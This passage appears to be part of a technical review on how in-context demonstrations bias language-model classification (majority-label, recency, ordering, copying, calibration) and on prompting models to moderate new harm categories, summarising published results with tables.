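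Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the harder set of arithmetic word problems fell from 50.5% to 28.2% when the demonstrations contained irrelevant numbers. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, also dated, did not lose accuracy on that set.

### The majority label

Other effects of demonstrations depend on how often a label appears in the prompt and where, and they don't require unusual wording. Suppose a prompt for the two riot categories contains these examples:

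> Two student unions fought with sticks. → RIOT
>
> Rival fans clashed outside a stadium. → RIOT
>
> A crowd looted shops during a power cut. → RIOT
>
> Marchers at a rally over water prices stoned the police. →

A label that appears more often than the others in a prompt can look like the usual answer, even when every demonstration is labeled correctly. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found this effect in GPT-3 and called it majority-label bias. When the prompt had only one demonstration, the model often repeated that demonstration's label. On DBPedia, a dataset with 14 topics, average accuracy dropped from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one.

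The bias persists in small recent models. *In-Context Fixation* tested six base models (models without instruction tuning) with up to 8 billion parameters, including some from the 2026 Qwen3.5 family. The models had to tell descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats. Accuracy on dogs was 0 to 12% when all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", and 51 to 86% when the labels were balanced. Models from all three families tested had scored 90 to 100% with no demonstrations, so even the balanced prompts seem to have lowered accuracy. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and zero when all eight were.

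These labels were not necessarily all correct, so the experiment measures the effect of repeating a label more than the harm from correct examples. The prompts also lacked the formatting that chat models expect. With that formatting, the gap between balanced and one-sided prompts shrank to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and reversed in another instruction-tuned model.

*Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026) tested two somewhat older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a more realistic task, inferring students' learning styles from their conversations with an AI tutor. With demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-4o recognised 112 of 114 "sensing" learners and none of the 39 "intuitive" ones. Its accuracy was 73%, slightly below the 75% that always answering "sensing" would have given. According to the study, demonstrations strengthened a preference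 that both models already had without them. On another pair of styles, they reversed GPT-4o's preference. The balance of labels in the prompt may not be the cause, but the error is of the same kind, since the model fails to recognise the rarer category.

### The most recent label

Here the last label in the prompt is the odd one out:

> The plot never drags. → positive
>
> Her best film yet. → positive
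>
> I laughed all the way through. → positive
>
> The sound is terrible. → negative
>
> A lovely surprise. →

When Zhao and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 three positive demonstrations followed by a negative one, nearly 90% of its answers were "negative", although half the test sentences were positive. The tendency to repeat the last label, called recency bias, outweighed the positive majority among the demonstrations. The pattern was similar when the model had to recall facts. It gave the answers from the first two demonstrations about 8 percentage points more often than they were correct, and those from the third and fourth 14 and 16 points more often.

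*In-Context Fixation* found a strong version of this bias. A single counterexample raised accuracy from 0 to 100% when placed just before the query but had no effect at the start of the prompt.

But recent models do not all favour the end of the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, the opposing heads that Gao and Gao identified cancel the bias on average. Qiu and colleagues placed 28 edited demonstrations either before or after four ordinary ones. Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% when the edited ones came last, next to the query, and 70.1% when they came first. They took this to mean that smaller models are strongly sensitive to recent examples. In their own results, however, Llama-3.1-8B did better with the edited ones last (92.8%) than first (85.2%).

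### The order of the demonstrations

Reordering changes neither the examples nor the number of times each label appears. These two prompts contain the same information:

> The sets fell over. → negative
>
> Her best film yet. → positive
>
> Worth seeing twice. →

> Her best film yet. → positive
>
> The sets fell over. → negative
>
> Worth seeing twice. →

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-3's accuracy in sentiment analysis ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order of four demonstrations. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four examples on versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The same order gave 88.7% accuracy in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 51.6% in a smaller model of the same family. Recency alone cannot explain these results, because the best sequence of labels also changed from model to model.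 In most of the low-accuracy orders, the models gave one label far too often.

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated such tests on newer models, including Gemma-3-27B and GPT-5-nano. Their classification prompts had two demonstrations per category, so no label was in the majority. They compared ten orders of each set of examples with ten different sets in the same order. Across all models and datasets, order affected accuracy almost as much as the choice of examples did, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points between orders and 2.3 points between sets.

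The order of demonstrations evidently still affects scores, but usually much less than it did in GPT-3. The effect also varies between tasks. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5-nano's standard deviation between orders was 6.1 points on DBPedia and 0.9 points on sorting news by location, while Gemma-3-27B's was 0.5 and 1.0. They did not compare these scores with a zero-shot prompt, so we can't tell from their tests whether a bad order is worse than having no demonstrations.

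### Copying from a near-duplicate

A demonstration can also be misleading because it resembles the query too closely. Take a coding scheme that excludes supportive gatherings from "protest":

> Hundreds marched to the town hall against the bypass. → PROTEST
>
> The council postponed its budget vote. → OTHER
>
> Hundreds marched to the town hall in support of the bypass. →

A correctly labeled demonstration can lead a model to the wrong answer when the query is almost identical to it but belongs in another category. For example, the model may copy the label PROTEST from the demonstration when the right answer is OTHER. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) called this tendency to repeat the label of a very similar example the copying effect. To measure it, they put the query itself among the demonstrations, with either the right or the wrong label. GPT-J repeated the duplicate's label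 in 90.8% of cases when that label was right and in 73.9% when it was wrong. For GPT-NeoX, the figures were 94.2% and 81.7%. The figures for wrong labels are the better measure of copying, because a model that gives the correct label may simply have known the answer.

These models date from 2021 and 2022, and the test used exact duplicates. Qwen3.5-9B and other recent models were less accurate on edited queries. This looks like the same effect, since those queries closely resemble sentences with the opposite label, but Qiu and colleagues did not test for copying.

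Copying labels from demonstrations can also help. It probably explains much of why retrieved demonstrations worked so well for Mishra and colleagues, where a simple vote among the retrieved labels achieved most of Mistral's gain on two datasets. Copying fails when a small difference in wording changes the category, as happens near a boundary that an institution has redrawn.

Lyu and colleagues reduced copying by replacing each retrieved sentence with the one next to it in the source text and using synonyms for the labels in the demonstrations. Together, these changes raised GPT-J's average score on six datasets from 58.5% to 65.8%. But the method gives its demonstrations random labels, so copying those labels is harmful. With correct labels, using more distant examples could discard useful information.

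### How numerical anchoring differs

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. It can look like majority-label or recency bias, but it needs no demonstrations. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked models questions such as the weight of a pelican, with or without an irrelevant statement that a slot machine had stopped on 114. In other questions, they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given figure. For these, they measured

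anchor index = (median estimate after high figure − median estimate after low figure) ÷ (high figure − low figure)

If the suggested numbers of fjords in Norway were 2,500 and 500, and the median estimates were 1,500 and 1,100, the index would be 400/2,000, or 0.2. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. For irrelevant numbers, the estimate had to change by more than 20% on average. By these criteria, 22% to 61% of questions were anchored, depending on the model. The two reasoning models they tested had the lowest rates.

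The number in such a prompt shifts an estimate along a scale but is not the answer to an example, whereas a demonstration shows an answer in the required format and shifts the choice between labels. The two effects could combine if a moderation team asked for a severity score from 0 to 100 and all its demonstrations had high scores, but Huang and colleagues did not test that. Their remedies also had inconsistent results. Asking the model to set its own standard before answering reduced the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at about 40% in Qwen2.5-7B.

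### Calibration

Zhao and colleagues proposed measuring a prompt's bias and then removing it. They replaced the query with a text that has no content, such as "N/A", and recorded the probability of each label. They then corrected the model's answers to real queries:

corrected score of a label = P(label | query) ÷ P(label | "N/A")

In one prompt with a negative and a positive example, GPT-3 gave the input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Suppose it gives a real review a 58% probability of being positive. Dividing each of the review's probabilities by the matching one for "N/A" gives corrected scores of 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the answer changes from "positive" to "negative".

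Calibration with the "N/A" method raised accuracy by up to 30 points in GPT-2 and GPT-3. The average benefit in later tests was smaller. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) tested Bloom with four demonstrations on nine datasets. Average accuracy was 71.7% without calibration, 75.9% with the "N/A" method, and 78.5% with the paper's own method, which groups the model's outputs into clusters and then assigns labels to the clusters.

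Calibration corrects a general shift towards one label, but it cannot help if the model no longer ranks the texts correctly. *In-Context Fixation* tested the "N/A" method on Pythia-1B with demonstrations that all had the same label. Accuracy rose from 0 to 100% on an arithmetic task and from 0 to 60% on a task about dogs and cats, but stayed at 0% on a task about negation.

The bias depends on the demonstrations, so retrieving different demonstrations for each query means estimating the bias again each time. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that this can take too much computation. Many calibration methods also assume that each label is a single token, according to *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes calibrating the whole label instead. This matters for multi-token names like VIOLENT_PROTEST.

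### Reordering and balancing

Lu and colleagues looked for good orders of the demonstrations without extra labelled data. They had the model generate new texts, classified these with each candidate order, and preferred orders that produced an even mix of labels or, in another version, orders that left the model less certain of its answers. They report an average relative improvement of 13% across models and eleven datasets. The largest GPT-3 benefited much less, with average accuracy rising from 80.6% to 81.2% when they preferred orders that left it less certain. An even mix of labels is a poor target when the new category is rare, because the method would then favour prompts that flag it too often.

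Choosing an order for the demonstrations is simpler with labelled data. Li and colleagues tested 128 orders on 1,000 labelled examples and kept the best one. Over 36 combinations of model and classification dataset, it beat an average order by a median of 3 points. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 32.6% to 63.7% on DBPedia, while Gemma-7B got slightly worse. About 250 labelled examples were enough, but someone with a new category rarely has that many. The best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than a random order on another, so a team probably can't reuse an order that worked elsewhere.

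Balancing the labels takes less work, since it only affects which examples go into the prompt. It prevents the extreme failures in *In-Context Fixation*, but the benefit on real categories is less certain. In the experiments by Mishra and colleagues, balancing the random demonstrations helped on CCC but slightly lowered scores on the other two datasets.

Balancing the answers in demonstrations can even worsen a related bias, in which a model favours a multiple-choice option because of its place in the list. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that demonstrations improved performance overall, but spreading their correct answers evenly over the option labels sometimes strengthened this bias in models with fewer than a trillion parameters. When models reasoned at length before answering, their performance was nearly the same wherever the information appeared.

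## Demonstrations that show other categories than the one tested

A team that has just invented a category often has no labelled examples of it, but plenty for its older categories. It can put those in the prompt and describe the new category in words. For the drone category, with an invented definition and reports, the prompt might look like this:

> [Definitions of RIOT and VIOLENT_PROTEST]
>
> DRONE_ASSASSINATION: an unmanned aircraft kills a person.
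>
> Report: Members of two student unions fought with sticks outside a hostel.
>
> Label: RIOT
>
> Report: Shopkeepers stoned a patrol that had come to clear their stalls.
>
> Label: VIOLENT_PROTEST
>
> Report: A drone fired on a militant's house and killed a neighbour.
>
> Label:

The two demonstrations show the format and style, but they don't help decide whether the death of somebody other than the target counts, because both labels would be correct either way. An example from another category can help locate the boundary only if the example is close to it. For instance, a similar strike labeled OTHER would suggest that bystanders don't count.

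The cleanest test would keep every label and definition in the prompt, remove all demonstrations of one category, and measure how often the model still recognises that category. Such tests seem to be rare for intents (what a user wants from an assistant), entity types and relation types. Most of the evidence comes from prompts whose demonstrations belong to a different task.

### Learning the format from another task

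*Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks* (Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) tested three models, all now dated, with a single demonstration from another task. It combined ten source tasks, such as sorting news by topic, with five target tasks, four of them multiple-choice. All prompts, including the zero-shot ones, defined the target task in words. The target tasks were new only in that the prompts contained no examples of them. They are public datasets, so the models may have seen them in training.

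Averaged over the 50 combinations, the demonstration raised accuracy by 107% in relative terms for LLaMA-2-7B, 18.6% for LLaMA-2-13B, and only 3.2% for GPT-3.5. The smallest model's large gain mostly reflects how badly it did without a demonstration. Its zero-shot accuracy was 4.2% on medical exam questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so it must usually have failed to give a valid answer. One example of sorting news by topic raised this to 26.8%, about the level of guessing, so the example evidently showed the model how to give a valid answer without improving its medical knowledge.

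GPT-3.5 already did much better than guessing on the multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy on these questions, averaged over the ten source tasks, changed by 2 points or less, mostly for the worse. Its overall gain came from the fifth task, sorting financial news by sentiment, where it improved by 16 points.

Adding more examples from the source task did not help and sometimes lowered accuracy. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) reports something similar for examples that come from the right task but don't resemble the query. Adding more of these mainly made the model more confident about which task it was doing.

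Format can also be the main obstacle for newer systems. In *Decompose and Recompose* (2026), a language model writes action sequences for a robot, and the demonstrations show tasks other than the one the robot has to perform. Without demonstrations, the model produced no valid sequences, so its success rate was 0%. The rate rose to 19.8% with five demonstrations and 26.4% with 20.

Written instructions can supply a format too. In older experiments with GPT-4, Kwon, Di Palo and Johns (2024), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators*, wrote a single prompt without examples for tasks such as opening a bottle or hanging up a towel. For comparison, they took the prompt of an earlier system, Code as Policies, and added one example from each of up to 20 other tasks. The examples raised the earlier prompt's success rate on ten tasks they did not cover, but never above 34%, while the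 prompt without examples reached 46%.

This result does not show that the examples did harm, because the two prompts differed in much else:

- The Code as Policies prompt kept its original 77 examples and had the model call ready-made movements. The other prompt asked for the gripper's whole path and gave advice on planning and avoiding collisions.
- Kwon and colleagues had already tried out parts of their own prompt on two of the ten tasks.
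- If each task had five trials, as in the rest of the study, the gap is 23 successes against 17 out of 50.

### Labels that no example shows

Chatterjee and colleagues warn that models tend to copy labels from the source task. This copying is clearest on the financial news task, whose labels are positive, negative and neutral. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Source of the single example | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | GPT-3.5 |
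|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 34.1 | 65.4 | 57.5 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 65.0 | 72.8 | 75.6 |
| News topics | 62.1 | 78.6 | 83.6 |
| Common-sense questions | 14.6 | 61.7 | 82.0 |
| Names in a text | 0.4 | 13.2 | 64.3 |
| Parts of speech | 1.4 | 2.2 | 50.3 |

Given one example of part-of-speech tagging, the LLaMA models almost never answered correctly. They presumably answered with tags, even though the definition was for a sentiment task. GPT-3.5, a stronger model, lost only 7 points, so it seems to have relied more on the definition.

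The film reviews come closest to testing an allowed label that no example shows, because they are only positive or negative, while the financial task also allows "neutral". When the single example came from the financial task itself, LLaMA-2-7B scored exactly 33.3%. This suggests that the three labels were equally common and that the model always gave the same one, perhaps the one it had just seen. If the labels were equally common, a model that never answered "neutral" could get at most 66.7% right. With a film review as its example, LLaMA-2-7B scored 65.0%, so it may have almost never answered "neutral". The two stronger models exceeded 66.7%, so they must have answered "neutral" at least sometimes.

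That evidence is indirect and comes from old models, but it is consistent with Mishra and colleagues' finding that macro-F1 fell when retrieved demonstrations seldom included the rare categories. A team that adds a category can check for this problem by comparing recall on the new category with and without the old examples.

### Learning a procedure

Examples from other tasks can also show a model how to work through a problem. In *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models solved problems from one reasoning benchmark and questions from another. Gemma-3-27B, a 2025 model, solved about 78% of a set of deduction puzzles without demonstrations. Examples from a benchmark of formal proofs raised its score by 9 to 12 percentage points, depending on the selection method. On the same puzzles, the 4-billion-parameter version lost 19 points when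 the researchers selected proofs by keyword search and gained 0.3 points when they searched by meaning.

Liu and colleagues conclude that only models above a certain size benefit reliably, and that the examples repair the structure of a model's reasoning. In one case, the model included an intermediate step only when it was given the example. However, arithmetic word problems raised Gemma-3-27B's score on the deduction puzzles by 7 to 12 points, almost as much as proofs did. The benefit may therefore come from seeing any problem worked out carefully rather than from a shared logical structure.

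Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether the examples need to be as complex as the question, using questions about invented categories. In an easy question, the model is told that Amy, Pamela and Jerry are "dalpists" and that all three are rainy, and it has to propose that all dalpists are rainy. Repeating that each of them is rainy would also explain the observations, but less simply. In harder questions, categories contain other categories, up to four levels deep, and several rules are missing. The zero-shot prompt contains all the relevant facts, so the model has to apply a familiar kind of reasoning to new names.

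The researchers added eight demonstrations with step-by-step proofs. When these had as many levels as the test question, models found the simplest explanation more often on questions with three or four levels. When each demonstration had only one level and one missing rule, they did not improve significantly. Both sets included every type of rule that the models had to find, so seeing each type was apparently not enough. The demonstrations probably also had to show how to search through several levels.

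The matching examples had only a slight advantage, though. With 100 questions per condition, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points, so the test could have missed a small benefit from the simpler examples. The demonstrations also led to a new kind of mistake, in which models sometimes answered with a category or name that appeared only in the examples.

On the Bayesian view described earlier, demonstrations cannot raise the probability of a task whose prior probability is zero. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) accept this in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, but argue that a model can still perform such a task if a plan divides it into steps that the model's training covered. The demonstrations then only need to identify each step, and the total error is at most the sum of the errors in the steps.

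For the drone category, the steps could be to check whether a drone attacked, whether somebody died, and whether that person was the target. If each check were wrong 3% of the time, the final label would be wrong at most 9% of the time. But this assumes that somebody has already supplied the right steps, and for a new category, writing those steps amounts to writing the definition. The steps also have to be familiar to the model. When Tong and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B add seven-digit numbers using steps it could not do reliably, it did worse than when it gave the answer directly.

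### Examples that fit two rules

Even examples of the right task can leave its rule open. Tong and colleagues illustrate this with two short prompts:

> Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?

> Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul, USA → ?

Tokyo and Paris are both the capital and the largest city of their countries, so the first prompt fits two rules. The capital rule gives Washington as the answer, and the largest-city rule gives New York. Sydney and Istanbul are the largest cities of their countries but not the capitals, so the second prompt fits only the largest-city rule.

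The Bayesian formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a model initially assigns the rule "capital" ten times the probability of "largest city". Each rule gives its own answer a probability of 0.95 and any particular wrong city 0.01.

| Demonstrations | Weight of "capital" | Weight of "largest city" | Probability of "largest city" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Tokyo and Paris | 10 × 0.95² = 9.03 | 0.95² = 0.90 | 9% |
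| Sydney | 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 | 0.95 | 90% |
| Sydney and Istanbul | 10 × 0.01² = 0.001 | 0.95² = 0.90 | 99.9% |

A hundred examples like Tokyo would leave the probability at 9%, while a single example like Sydney raises it to 90%. Demonstrations drawn only from older categories usually provide as little information about the new category's boundary as Tokyo does about which of the two rules is correct.

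Tong and colleagues tested the idea by asking two Qwen3 models to name the sport associated with a country. One pool of examples used distinctive national or traditional sports, which point to a single rule, while the other used sports that several rules could explain. The table shows the larger model's accuracy in percent.

| Number of examples | Ambiguous | Identifying |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.5 | 42.1 |
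| 4 | 26.7 | 54.2 |
| 8 | 20.2 | 60.2 |

More examples helped only if they were identifying. The drop from 26.5% to 20.2% is within the variation between runs. On a second task, matching companies with people such as their founders, the model scored 84.5% with eight identifying examples and 64.8% with eight ambiguous ones.

Each pool contained only ten examples. The study has no zero-shot condition for these tasks, so it can't show whether ambiguous examples are worse than none. Some of the ambiguous examples may also have favoured a wrong rule, such as naming each country's most popular sport.

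An experiment with arithmetic avoids this second problem. Tong and colleagues trained small transformers to work out from examples whether the task was addition, subtraction or multiplication. The example 0, 0 → 0 fits all three operations. When every example distinguished between the operations, the error rate fell from 50% with one example to 6% with eight. When only a quarter of the examples distinguished between them and the rest were 0, 0 → 0, the error rate was still 45% with eight examples.

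The most useful examples for a new category are therefore likely to be cases on either side of its boundary, including some that look like members but belong elsewhere. The results with negated sentences in the previous section suggest adding some ordinary cases as well, so that the model doesn't treat unusual cases as typical.

### Describing the new type instead

A definition can state a category's boundary directly, but this helps only if the model follows it. In *GoLLIE*, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama to find entities and events in text using the written guidelines for each label. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same datasets with only the label names, then tested both versions on other datasets without full demonstrations in the prompt. A label counted as unseen if neither it nor a close equivalent occurred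 in the fine-tuning data, although Code Llama's earlier training may well have included the concept.

With guidelines, average F1 rose from 0.423 to 0.553 on the new datasets and from 0.316 to 0.475 on unseen labels alone. Some of the largest gains came from labels with ambiguous names. For "trailer", in a dataset about films, F1 rose from 0 to 0.764.

The guidelines did not always overcome what the model had already learned. The model kept labelling scientists as "person", and F1 for "scientist" rose only from 0.021 to 0.058. On the unseen event types in the WikiEvents dataset, the guidelines lowered F1 from 0.572 to 0.450.

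Part of the benefit came from examples in the guidelines, which defined each category and listed a few typical members, such as "Java" and "Python" for programming languages. Removing these lists lowered average F1 from 0.553 to 0.499, so they contributed about 0.05 of the total gain of 0.13. The lists show members of the tested category, but they aren't demonstrations because they don't pair an input with its correct output.

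The training was important too. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, scored only about 0.20 on texts about music and politics, even when its prompt included guidelines. These models are old, and current ones follow written instructions much better, so they may be able to use a definition without fine-tuning.

In *Instruction-Tuning LLMs for Event Extraction with Annotation Guidelines*, Srivastava, Pati and Yao (2025) applied the method to events, which are harder because the model must also find who did what to whom. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset and tested it on another with a different set of event types. The scores below are F1 for identifying participants and their roles. "Contrasting examples" are training texts paired with event types that do not occur in them.

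| Trained on → tested on | Contrasting examples in training | Without guidelines | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE05 → RichERE | No | 0.227 | 0.261 |
| ACE05 → RichERE | Yes | 0.259 | 0.445 |
| RichERE → ACE05 | No | 0.166 | 0.198 |
| RichERE → ACE05 | Yes | 0.252 | 0.362 |

Guidelines helped in both directions, but much more when training had also shown the model what an event type excludes. It is unclear how much they help with event types the model hasn't seen, because the two datasets overlap and the study reports no separate score for those types.

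These guidelines also required labelled data, because GPT-4o wrote them from ten examples of each event type and 15 texts in which the event did not occur. A team without any examples of the new category therefore could not use this method.

Guidelines written by people did worse. They were available only for ACE05, and when Srivastava and colleagues trained and tested the model on that dataset with contrasting examples, human guidelines lowered F1 from 0.620 to 0.431. They attribute this to a lack of explicit contrasts between similar events, such as extradition and ordinary transport, but the human definition of extradition already mentions legal proceedings. The human guidelines also had only one wording per event type, whereas the best machine-written ones had five. Two sets of machine-written guidelines with a single wording did no better, at 0.393 and 0.411. The low score may therefore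 be due more to training on one fixed text than to the quality of the human definitions.

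## Tests on harm categories and moderation policies new to the model

Online platforms change their moderation policies often, and a classifier trained on the old policy keeps applying it until it is retrained. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Class-RAG* that retraining takes days to weeks, whereas new examples can take effect within minutes to hours. A moderation team therefore often receives a new harm category as a paragraph of policy text and a few labeled posts. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) illustrates two ways to give a language model this material, one with only the policy text and one that adds examples of content that does and doesn't break the policy.

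Moderation tasks can also test whether a model follows the policy in its prompt, because the same item can have different correct answers under different policies. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) pairs each image with two policies that require different answers, and gives credit only when a model gets both right. A model that ignores the policy gets half of the individual answers right but scores zero on the pairs. Most older tools and tests were not built for policies that vary. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) and *SafePyramid* (2026) both point out that existing safety classifiers mostly assume one fixed list of harms.

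In the studies below, a category is usually new because the model was fine-tuned on a different policy or had no moderation fine-tuning. The harm itself is rarely new, since models trained on web text have been exposed to hate speech and threats.

### Opposite results on the same benchmark

In *Llama Guard* (2023), Inan, Upasani and colleagues fine-tuned the now-dated Llama-2-7B to detect six categories of harm. They used about 10,500 labelled messages, and each training prompt listed the categories to check. They sometimes removed the category that a message violated from the prompt and changed the message's label to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply the categories listed in the prompt. They then tested the model on 1,680 messages that OpenAI had labelled under its own taxonomy.

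| Prompt | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard's original categories | 0.837 |
| OpenAI's categories with short descriptions | 0.847 |
| The same, with 2 to 4 examples per category | 0.872 |

The examples added 0.025, compared with 0.010 for the new descriptions, and lifted the model above OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scored 0.856. But these scores measure only whether the model can tell that a message breaks some rule. The model already did this well with its old categories, which overlap with OpenAI's. OpenAI's taxonomy also covers harassment, graphic violence and sexual content involving minors, on which Llama Guard's training had given no specific guidance. When Inan and colleagues scored each category separately, the results were lower, but examples again helped.

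Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result on the same OpenAI dataset in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*. They gave two general-purpose models either a one-sentence definition of a category or three unsafe and three safe examples, drawn at random. The table shows their F1 scores.

| Category | Llama 3.1 8B, definition | Llama 3.1 8B, examples | Qwen2.5 7B, definition | Qwen2.5 7B, examples |
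|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.916 | 0.923 | 0.939 | 0.927 |
| Hate | 0.757 | 0.728 | 0.817 | 0.803 |
| Violence | 0.658 | 0.582 | 0.782 | 0.645 |
| Harassment | 0.640 | 0.610 | 0.670 | 0.551 |
| Self-harm | 0.788 | 0.691 | 0.842 | 0.779 |
| Average | 0.752 | 0.707 | 0.810 | 0.741 |

The examples did worse than the definition in nine of ten cases. The largest loss was on violence, where the definition covers content that glorifies violence or celebrates suffering. Six random messages may not show that merely describing violence is allowed.

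The two studies share a dataset but differ in almost everything else:

| | Inan and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuned for moderation | General-purpose |
| Prompt without examples | Descriptions of the categories | One-sentence definition of one category |
| Prompt with examples | Descriptions and examples | Examples, possibly without the definition |
| Examples | 2 to 4 per category | 6 for the tested category |
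| Safe examples | Hard negatives | Random |
| Score | AUPRC for any violation | F1 for each category |

A hard negative is a harmless item that resembles a violation. For a harassment category, invented examples could look like this:

> I'll keep calling your office until you quit. → violates
>
> I'll keep calling your office until somebody answers. → allowed
>
> Does anyone know a good dentist in Leeds? → allowed

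The second message is a hard negative that shows repeated calls alone don't count as harassment. The question about the dentist is compatible with almost any definition of harassment. This difference could explain much of the clash, and it is consistent with Tong and colleagues' finding that extra examples help only if they rule out a competing interpretation. However, neither moderation study compared hard negatives with random ones.

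The choice of score could matter too. If half the examples in a prompt are unsafe, they could change how readily a model flags messages and so lower F1, even if AUPRC stayed the same or improved. Neither study reports both scores with and without examples, so this explanation is also untested.

Wu and colleagues do not specify whether they kept the definition in the prompt when they added examples. But in the toxicity experiments by Casanova and colleagues, random examples lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models Wu and colleagues used, even with the definition in the prompt. A missing definition is therefore not needed to explain a loss with random examples, at least in that model.

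Moderation fine-tuning could also explain the conflict, and the image experiments described below partly test this. For now, the conflict suggests caution about using random examples with small general-purpose models, but it doesn't show that carefully chosen examples are useless.

Wu and colleagues mainly wanted to improve the policy text. Their system searches the web, extracts rules from the pages it finds, and sorts them into a policy document. With these rules in the prompt, average F1 rose to 0.792 for Llama and 0.831 for Qwen, whereas adding examples had not helped.

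The researchers also tested GPT-4o on advertisements, using an advertising company's policy. For misleading financial claims, the model reached an F1 of 0.553 with a one-sentence definition, only 0.597 with rules from the web, and 0.833 with the company's own rules. The category depends on the company's compliance wording, which a web search can't recover. Examples of past decisions might convey some of that wording, but this experiment didn't test prompts with examples.

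### Images of harms outside the training set

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEVISION*, fine-tuned models with 2 and 8 billion parameters to moderate images, then tested them on eight categories outside the training set: alcohol, bloody images, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. Some of these overlapped with the training categories, which included violence, disasters, and a joint category for weapons and substance abuse that probably covered guns and cocaine. Gambling and cults have no obvious counterpart among the training categories.

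Harmful images are hard to collect, so the researchers wrote text examples from the category definitions instead of using images. The best format gave the category's name and a detailed explanation in a structured layout. Such examples are closer to an expanded definition than to the usual demonstrations. A team can write them without labelled data, but they can't reveal a convention that the definition leaves out.

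The 8-billion-parameter model improved as the number of examples rose to four, then got worse. GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, two general-purpose models, scored about the same with zero to ten examples. The 2-billion-parameter model did poorly throughout because it kept assigning images to the categories from its training, even when the prompt defined new ones.

This somewhat supports the idea that examples help models fine-tuned for moderation more than general-purpose ones. A model trained on a fixed list of harms may need extra help to judge harms outside it. But the benefit doesn't extend to all specialised models. Xu and colleagues gave the same kind of policy and four examples to two others, LLaVAGuard and Llama Guard 3, and both did much worse than the general-purpose models.

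### Written policy or past decisions on Bluesky

The most direct comparison between rules and examples uses posts from the social network Bluesky. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, built a benchmark called ModerationBench from 4,000 posts, many with images. It has four sets of 1,000 posts:

- Random posts, of which human annotators judged 2.7% harmful.
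- Posts that Bluesky had already moderated, of which they judged 83.7% harmful.
- Unmoderated posts that closely resemble moderated ones, of which they judged 34.6% harmful.
- Posts from news organisations, universities and similar accounts, none of which they judged harmful.

The written policy consists of label descriptions (242 words), the platform's general principles (1,574 words) and detailed rules (1,198 words). Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers drafted the detailed rules with an AI model's help, mainly from the documentation of the image classifier that Bluesky uses. The categories cover familiar harms such as graphic violence, rudeness and threats, and are new only in how Bluesky defines them. The models may well have seen the public parts of the policy in training.

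The prompts with examples included ten posts that Bluesky had moderated under each of nine labels, plus ten safe posts. The researchers chose the moderated posts at random, took the most typical ones for each label, or retrieved those most similar to the post under review. The most typical posts were those whose numerical representations were closest to the average for their label. Every prompt with examples included posts from the categories being tested.

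Typical examples worked best for most models. The table compares them with the full policy on random posts.

| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, full policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5, typical examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, full policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4, typical examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6, full policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
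| GPT-5.6, typical examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Gemini 3.5, the best model, scored almost the same with the policy (0.60) as with the examples (0.59). The recall figures all fit whole numbers out of 24, which suggests that the scores rest on only 24 harmful posts. If so, Gemini found 16 of them with either prompt. It wrongly flagged about 13 harmless posts with the policy and 14 with the examples, so the difference in scores comes from a single post. With so few harmful posts, its recall of 0.67 is uncertain by almost 0.2 in either direction.

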